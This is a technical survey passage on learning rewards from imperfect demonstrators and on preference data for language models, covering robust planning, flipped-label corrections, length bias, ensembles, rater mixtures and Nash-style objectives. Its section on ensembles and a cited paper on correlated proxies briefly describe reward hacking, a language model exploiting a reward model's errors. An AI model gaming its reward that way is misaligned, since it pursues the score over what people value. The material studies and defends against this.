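BROIL needs a posterior, and so a prior and a human model. Methods based on the feasible reward set need only limits on the demonstrator's shortfall. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, include a reward r in the set if

L ≤ (best possible return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ U

The designer supplies L and U. If both are zero, the demonstrator is optimal. The paper proves that a learner can't estimate this set of rewards efficiently when there are very many states, even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Lazzati and colleagues therefore give each reward a score instead of classifying it as inside or outside the set. With an optimal demonstrator, the score is the demonstrator's shortfall under that reward, and a smaller shortfall means a better fit.

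A learner can use the set of plausible rewards without choosing one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the learner chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. It also reports that loss, so the user can decide whether to collect more evidence.

In the paper's example, Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the learner has to estimate how much better she would rate a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the remaining set of rewards puts the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The learner outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. But the range includes zero, so the feedback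 doesn't settle whether Alice prefers right or left, and reporting only 0.2 would hide this.

### Why rewards need limits, and averaging over the set

Worst-case planning needs a limit on the size of the rewards. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't reveal the reward's scale, so without a limit, scaling up the reward can make any shortfall from the optimum arbitrarily large. Unless some policy is optimal under every reward in the set, every policy then has an infinite worst-case shortfall, and the learner has no basis for choosing among them.

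The usual remedy is to limit every reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that this limit is arbitrary and may bias the result. They also consider worst-case planning too conservative and hard to compute. They propose planning instead for the centroid, the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the set.

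An average over the plausible rewards also depends on the limits set on them. If the penalty for crossing the fragile floor could be 200 instead of 20, driving across would earn the delivery robot −11 on average, and even a robot that ignored risk would go round. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They instead limit how valuable states can be and how much worse one action can be than another, which makes every deterministic policy equally likely initially.

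The centroid then has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator with A available actions, it is, up to rescaling,

- 1 for taking the demonstrator's action in a state they visited
- 0 for taking any other action there
- 1/A for any action in a state they did not visit

A machine that maximises this reward copies the demonstrator where it can. It has no particular reason to avoid unfamiliar states, because the formula treats them as average, so the delivery robot would get no warning about the floor.

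Copying can also defeat the purpose of inferring a reward. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid in a grid with reversed controls, so the action for moving right moved the agent left. Under the resulting policy, the agent still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same states. If the demonstrator had been walking right to reach something, repeating their actions would take the agent away from it.

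### Demonstrators in a different environment

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, avoid rewarding particular actions for this reason. Their learner observes an expert whose environment responds differently from its own, such as an autonomous car that learns from drives in another model of car, and it has no information about the difference. It assigns rewards to states and searches for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did.

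The return it loses because of the difference is at most

γ · R / (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest absolute value of the reward, and d is the largest difference between the two environments over all states and actions. The difference for a state and action is found by comparing the probability of each next state in the two environments and adding up the absolute gaps. If one car skids on 5% more of its turns than the other, d is 0.1. With this d, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9, while the maximum possible return is 10. Viano and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so a better general guarantee would need further assumptions.

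The bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a slight error about the dynamics can ruin the inferred reward. The bound concerns how the learner behaves in its own environment, where it reproduces the expert's visits as well as it can. The inferred reward could still lead to bad behaviour in a third environment.

To make the learner more robust, Viano and colleagues train it against an adversary that, with a small probability 1 − α, decides where the learner goes next. Setting α = 0.9 covers every environment with d of up to 0.2. The adversary can have the same effect by occasionally taking over the learner's actions, so training needs only the learner's own environment. In simulations, the robust learner performed more stably than standard maximum-entropy IRL when the environments differed. The designer still has to guess how much the environments might differ.

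Sometimes the learner can't reproduce the expert's behaviour, as when a humanoid robot lacks a person's sense of touch. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that, with known dynamics and a finite list of policies, a learner can limit its loss to 3/(1 − γ) times the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour available to it, plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. What they call misspecification is a wrong assumption about what the learner can do. The method still assumes that the true reward is in the set of rewards it considers.

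### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

If several people pursue the same reward with different weaknesses, the learner can rule out any reward that doesn't fit all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives each demonstrator k a limit εₖ on their shortfall, finds the feasible set of rewards for each, and takes the intersection. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

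The paper proves two upper bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any remaining reward. The first is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. For example, if the mixture's visits differ from the optimal policy's by 0.05 in total and its average limit is 0.02, the shortfall is at most 0.07.

The second guarantee holds even without a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as every reward that would make the optimal policy look clearly suboptimal is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. That limit must be tight. The demonstrator's shortfall under a correct reward must be close enough to the limit that switching to the wrong reward pushes it over. For example, a demonstrator who falls short by 2 with a limit of 10 rules out very few rewards.

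In the main test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. When each demonstrator knew a different portal, increasing their number from 1 to 20 reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour, in which most demonstrators walk past any given portal. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the twentieth knew them all, the shortfall reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum-entropy IRL. The maximum-entropy baseline fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator, so the test doesn't show how much fitting β would have helped.

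They repeated the comparison with a small language model and five arithmetic tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The inferred reward was higher for the correct answer than for one with at most one error in 70% of comparisons on average, against 32% for maximum-entropy IRL. Giving all answers the same reward would score 50%.

There is less evidence against methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators. The paper proves that both ranking and maximum-entropy methods can keep a constant error on data for which the first guarantee is arbitrarily good. But it omits the ranking method from its reported tests, on the grounds that the method did worse than the other two and needs a strict order of demonstrators, which may not exist when people have different specialities.

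The grid results also measure less than they seem to. A reward that is the same everywhere would score perfectly, because the optimal policy has no shortfall under it, yet a machine that maximised it could do anything. The method avoids such rewards by choosing, from the intersection, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad. This leaves a single reward, and a machine that optimises it isn't hedging against the others in the set.

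### When the true reward is not in the set

All these methods protect against uncertainty about which of the considered rewards is right, but their guarantees don't cover a reward that the learner has left out. Suppose the delivery robot's owner mainly wants it to keep away from a sleeping baby, a goal that none of the ten rewards includes, and the route round the floor passes the cot. Going round might then earn −50, although the robot calculated a worst case of 5. Lowering λ makes this mistake more likely, because it favours the route past the cot. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

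Even with complete features, the declared limit on the shortfall can be too strict. Suppose a cyclist wants the fastest way home but doesn't know about a new bridge, so they take a route that is 6 minutes slower than necessary. If the designer declares that cyclists lose at most 5 minutes, the learner rules out speed as the goal. It may keep a reward for avoiding bridges, which fits the route perfectly. Data from more cyclists who haven't heard of the bridge won't correct this error.

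The intersection also can't be used to detect wrong limits. A constant reward fits every demonstrator, so the set never becomes empty, however badly the limits contradict the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes that the limits don't exclude the true reward, and advises designers who don't know the limits to start with loose ones and tighten them gradually while checking performance. Loose limits are safer, but they leave a larger set of rewards, which makes the worst case less useful.

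Designers can also build a broad set of plausible rewards without demonstrations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a written reward and optimizes a policy for the worst reward among those that have a chosen correlation with it under a reference policy. Fixing the mean and standard deviation of these rewards keeps the worst case finite. The set can include concerns that nobody listed, but the guarantee again depends on assuming that the true reward has the chosen correlation.

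### Whether planning for the worst is too cautious

Brown and colleagues argue that a max-min robot may avoid a harmless patch of red flooring because it could conceivably be lava, and that a car that considers only unlikely disasters may never merge onto a busy road. Their experiment supports this only in part, because some of LPAL's poor performance came from its attempt to match the demonstrator's features. A max-min robot can still lose a lot of reward, though. If the floor had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fragile, driving across would earn 9.97 on average, but the robot would still go round and earn 5.

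Whether this is excessive depends on how far the designer trusts the figure of 1 in 1,000. At that probability, the worst tenth of the posterior consists almost entirely of good outcomes, and the CVaR of driving across is 9.7, so BROIL would drive across at every λ, even λ = 0. That is sensible if the figure is right. But a learner with a wrong human model can be far too confident. If the true probability is 1 in 10, BROIL will still drive across, because it plans with the figure of 1 in 1,000. The max-min robot is protected as long as the bad reward stays on its list.

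In their work on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli defend planning for the worst case because the learner has a set of plausible rewards but no probabilities over them. Any average would depend on weights that the evidence doesn't supply. They later argue for the centroid, the average of the set, because worst-case planning is often too conservative to be useful. The two positions are compatible if the learner responds to a large worst-case loss by collecting more evidence and uses the average only when no more is available.

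A third option is to make the caution gradual. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on the training of language models from human feedback, replaces an uncertain reward r with

−τ · log(average of exp(−r/τ))

A very large τ gives the ordinary average, and a very small one the worst case. If r is normally distributed, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For the original ten rewards, the formula gives driving across a value of 6.6 when τ is 100 and −0.7 when τ is 10, compared with 5 for going round. In language-model training, τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's initial behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to tune the caution separately. The formula adds less caution when this penalty is stronger, because the model then has less freedom to exploit errors in the reward.

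## Preference data for language models: detecting and absorbing violations of the choice model

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores explain the choices. The raters are the demonstrators here, and the Bradley–Terry model takes the form:

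P(rater picks y₁ over y₂ | prompt x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength τ for departing from its initial behaviour. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores an answer y to a prompt x as τ · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the current and initial models.

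Both methods assume that each answer has one score shared by all raters and that the noise in each choice is independent. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that real preferences violate this choice model because people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and because different people want different things.

### A cycle that no single score fits

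Suppose three equally large groups of raters judge answers A, B and C. From best to worst, one group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show that no set of scores can fit them. A 2-to-1 split requires a score difference of log 2 (about 0.69), so A would have to score log 2 above B, B log 2 above C, and C log 2 above A. These differences add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a circle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even splits.

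With 300 comparisons per pair, the counts are 200 to 100 where the model predicts 150 to 150. A likelihood-ratio test compares this fit with a model that gives each pair its own probability:

2 × 3 × (200 · log(200/150) + 100 · log(100/150)) ≈ 102

The freer model has three probabilities and the Bradley–Terry model has two score differences, so the test has one degree of freedom. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time. At these proportions, 12 comparisons per pair would be enough to exceed that threshold.

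A different noise formula would barely help. If raters share one ranking and their noise is independent, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as either of those. The best-fitting model of this kind predicts 55.6% for A over B, B over C and A over C, which lowers the statistic only to about 91. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B fit as well as A, B, C, so the data don't favor any of the three.

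The test needs at least three answers to the same prompt, because a single score difference can reproduce any split between two answers. The reward model must also distinguish the answers. If it represents A and C identically, it averages their win rates against B, 2/3 and 1/3, to 1/2, and the test can't detect the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss above the best possible value is the sum of the information lost by merging answers and the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into one score.

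In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, finer representations reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This probably comes from how they fitted the scores. It can't be a limit on what a reward model could achieve, because a model with a finer representation can ignore the extra detail.

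Language models, which developers also use as raters, produce cycles too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items on each of four subjects: city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices departed from the rule that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with independent noise could not explain the departures. Keeping the wording and the order of the options constant did not remove them (p < 0.01 for every model and subject).

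### Disagreement that comparisons cannot show

Pairwise data often can't show why raters disagree. If raters split evenly between two answers, each rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may consider the answers equal and dislike having to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many choices are collected. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, tailor answers to users in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

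Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement between raters comes from stable preferences. When raters split evenly between two responses, two different raters disagree half the time. If one rater's two answers also disagree half the time, the choices are random, but if they disagree only 10% of the time, most raters have a stable preference. This test works only if raters don't repeat their first answer from memory. Letting raters abstain shows how often they have no preference. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, only repeated answers and abstentions together identified the right response in all three cases.

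A developer can also offer raters three answers instead of two. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly. Every pairwise comparison among a long, a medium and a short answer then splits evenly, as if nobody cared about length. But if each rater picks a favourite from all three, few choose the medium one. With Boltzmann choices and a score difference of 2 between neighbouring lengths, 44% of choices are long, 12% medium and 44% short, whereas indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time.

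*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies a theorem from econometrics to show that this holds generally. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the whole distribution of weights can be identified when each of many raters chooses once among three answers, but not when each chooses once between two. This requires that the features vary enough and that raters' tastes are unrelated to the questions they receive. Many varied comparisons from each rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of weights.

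Full rankings are even more informative. In the cyclic example, only three of the six possible rankings would occur, which would immediately reveal the three groups.

### What one score makes of mixed raters

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) identifies the compromise that results when a developer fits one score to raters with different preferences. With enough data, DPO ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative from the data. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons also rank answers this way.

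Borda counts discard much of the strength of people's preferences. In one example, three equally common types of rater judge summaries. The first type values long summaries at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so they get the highest Borda count.

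The ranking also depends on which alternatives the data contain. Shirali and colleagues show this with a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared as an alternative changed which reply had the highest Borda count, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

No method can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person, even without any other information about that person, allow an approximate correction.

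### Allowing for flipped labels

The simplest hedge treats some labels as mistakes. If a share ε of labels are the reverse of what the rater really preferred, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice, then

P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. With ε = 0.1, no single label can add more than 2.3 to the loss, however implausible the label is.

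The flip rate need not be the same for everyone. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) gives each rater their own, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) separates attentive users from casual ones. In December 2025, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let it vary by example:

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω · h)

Here h contains the two answers' average length, the difference in their lengths, their predictability under the language model, and the gap between their current scores. Training alternates between updating the weights ω and updating the language model.

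The effect is clearest for a label to which the language model assigns a low probability, such as p = 0.05. In ordinary DPO, this label pulls on the model with a strength of 0.95. If ε is 0.2, the pull drops to 0.12 under the method of Xu and colleagues. Two earlier corrections with a fixed flip rate, cDPO and rDPO, give 0.75 and 1.28, so rDPO pulls harder than ordinary DPO. If ε exceeds 0.5, the method of Xu and colleagues pulls the model toward the opposite label.

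Xu and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels in two data sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH_Golden. The table compares their method with the best of five others on each measure. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often another language model picks the trained model's answer over the one from before preference training.

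| Model and data | Flips added | Accuracy: best other | Accuracy: Xu and colleagues | Win rate: best other | Win rate: Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 75.8 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4 | 78.5 | 45.0 | 59.0 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 62.0 | 98.8 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
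| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | None | 70.8 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | None | 99.2 | 99.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The gains at 40% are very large, but these flips were unusually easy to undo. A program calculated each label's flip probability from the same kinds of features that the method uses, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. The flips therefore followed a rule that the learner could approximate even though it had only the length features. That explains why Llama's accuracy was no lower with 40% flips than with 20%. On the original labels, which contain the raters' own errors, the win rate hardly changed.

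### When raters prefer the longer answer

Raters' errors often favour a particular kind of answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 70% of the time because it looks more thorough. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the longer answer a reward lead of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the developer assumes that 10% of labels are randomly flipped, the inferred preference rate rises to 75%, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the lead grows to 1.10. The correction makes the error worse because it treats the length bias as a real preference partly hidden by random mistakes.

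Letting the flip rate vary by example does not solve this. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the flip rate can depend on how much the answers differ in length but not on which one is longer. The method could reverse all labels on pairs with a large difference in length, but it would then also reverse those where the longer answer was better. The same applies to a preference for confident answers.

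The large gains under artificial flips are therefore poor evidence that the method would correct such a bias. A failure might not show up in the win rates either, since the language model judging the answers may also favor long ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that variation in length can also change a fitted noise scale even when the strength of preference stays the same.

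A developer who suspects the bias can put it in the human model:

P(rater picks y₁) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + b · (length of y₁ − length of y₂))

The reward model then leaves out the b term when it scores answers. But the comparisons alone can't determine b, because a reward that includes a real preference for longer answers predicts the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this ambiguity for planners and rewards in general. The developer needs other evidence, such as comparisons between an answer and a padded copy with the same content.

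### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Training a language model against a reward model tends to exploit the reward model's errors. Raheja and Pochhi describe the typical pattern, in which the predicted reward keeps rising as the language model moves away from its initial behaviour, while the true reward peaks and then falls. An ensemble guards against this by fitting several reward models r₁, …, r_K to the same comparisons, with different random starts or subsets of the data, and scoring each answer cautiously:

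score(y) = average of rₖ(y) − c · (standard deviation of rₖ(y)), or score(y) = lowest rₖ(y)

Training on the lowest score each answer gets from an ensemble of reward models applies max-min planning to the ensemble. If three reward models score an ordinary answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and a strange one at 4.5, 4.0 and 0.5, training favours the ordinary answer because its lowest score is 1.9, compared with 0.5 for the strange one.

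Using an ensemble's pessimistic score helps if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. They will disagree about answers unlike any in the data, but if the raters preferred long answers, they will all have learned to score long answers highly. Their scores will then differ little, and the pessimistic score will be almost as wrong as the average. In the cyclic example, more data would bring all the reward models closer to equal scores, so their agreement would grow even though none of them fits the preferences.

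### Mixtures of rater types

A mixture gives each type of rater its own scores. Chidambaram and colleagues fit one with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that rater i belongs to type k,

γᵢₖ = ηₖ · Πⱼ Pₖ(choice j of rater i) / Σₗ ηₗ · Πⱼ Pₗ(choice j of rater i)

where ηₖ is the current share of type k. It then retrains a separate language model for each type, with rater i's choices weighted by γᵢₖ, and updates the shares.

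Suppose two types of rater are equally common, and each of a rater's choices is twice as likely under one type as under the other. The probability that the rater is of the likelier type is 67% after one choice and 97% after five. Anonymous data sets lose this information because they don't record which choices came from the same person.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps, using simulated raters who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy for the two opposites from 52% and 55% to 58% each, but lowered it for the remaining personality from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personality labels and far more data reached 71 to 77%, so the types were still hard to learn from three options, even though they were identifiable in theory.

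In another test, 1,500 simulated users each answered 32 survey questions, with replies following the frequencies of Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. The mixture was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. In all four countries, it produced larger score differences in favour of the chosen replies than the single model did.

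A developer who doesn't know a user's type must combine the models for each type into one. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret of any type, measured against that type's own best model. In the survey test, the combined model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model.

Shirali and colleagues object to a related approach that maximises the reward of the worst-off type. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward of one type changes none of its choices but can change which type is worst off. Regret avoids this problem because it is a difference between rewards, so the added constant cancels out.

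Chawla and colleagues also fitted mixtures to their language models' choices, with a chance αₖ of picking at random within each component:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

The πs are the components' weights and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in component k. Mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of 3.9 equally weighted rankings for the moral dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the components are different systems of value. But DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.1 for atomic half-lives, where only one ranking is correct, so some components may be different mistaken rankings.

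### Policies that no alternative beats

Preference games drop the score altogether. Raheja and Pochhi define the goal of this approach, Nash learning from human feedback, as a policy π\* such that for every other policy π

P(answer from π\* beats answer from π) ≥ 1/2

Such a policy exists even if preferences are cyclic. In the original example, it answers A, B and C each a third of the time. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two times in three.

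The result differs from the Bradley–Terry ranking when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score because it beats B so often, although most raters prefer C to A. The unbeaten policy answers with C two-thirds of the time and with A and B one-sixth of the time each. This policy doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

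However, a policy can win comparisons without giving people what they value most. In the example of the three types of rater, medium summaries narrowly beat both alternatives, so the unbeaten policy always produces them, as would a policy based on the Borda ranking. If raters are biased towards long answers, the unbeaten policy will also be long-winded.

An average win rate can hide serious failures on some prompts or against some opposing answers. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the average over opposing answers with a measure, such as CVaR, that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. They trained language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and counted a win only if an answer was both preferred and safer. A language model judged preference, and a second model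 scored harm.

On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best version won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same method trained on the average. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the figures were 40.3% and 33.8%. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported error ranges of about ±10 points overlap. The version that used CVaR over the worst eighth of opposing answers won only 30.8% of the time on the random prompts, and some cautious versions did slightly worse than the version trained on the average on the most harmful prompts.
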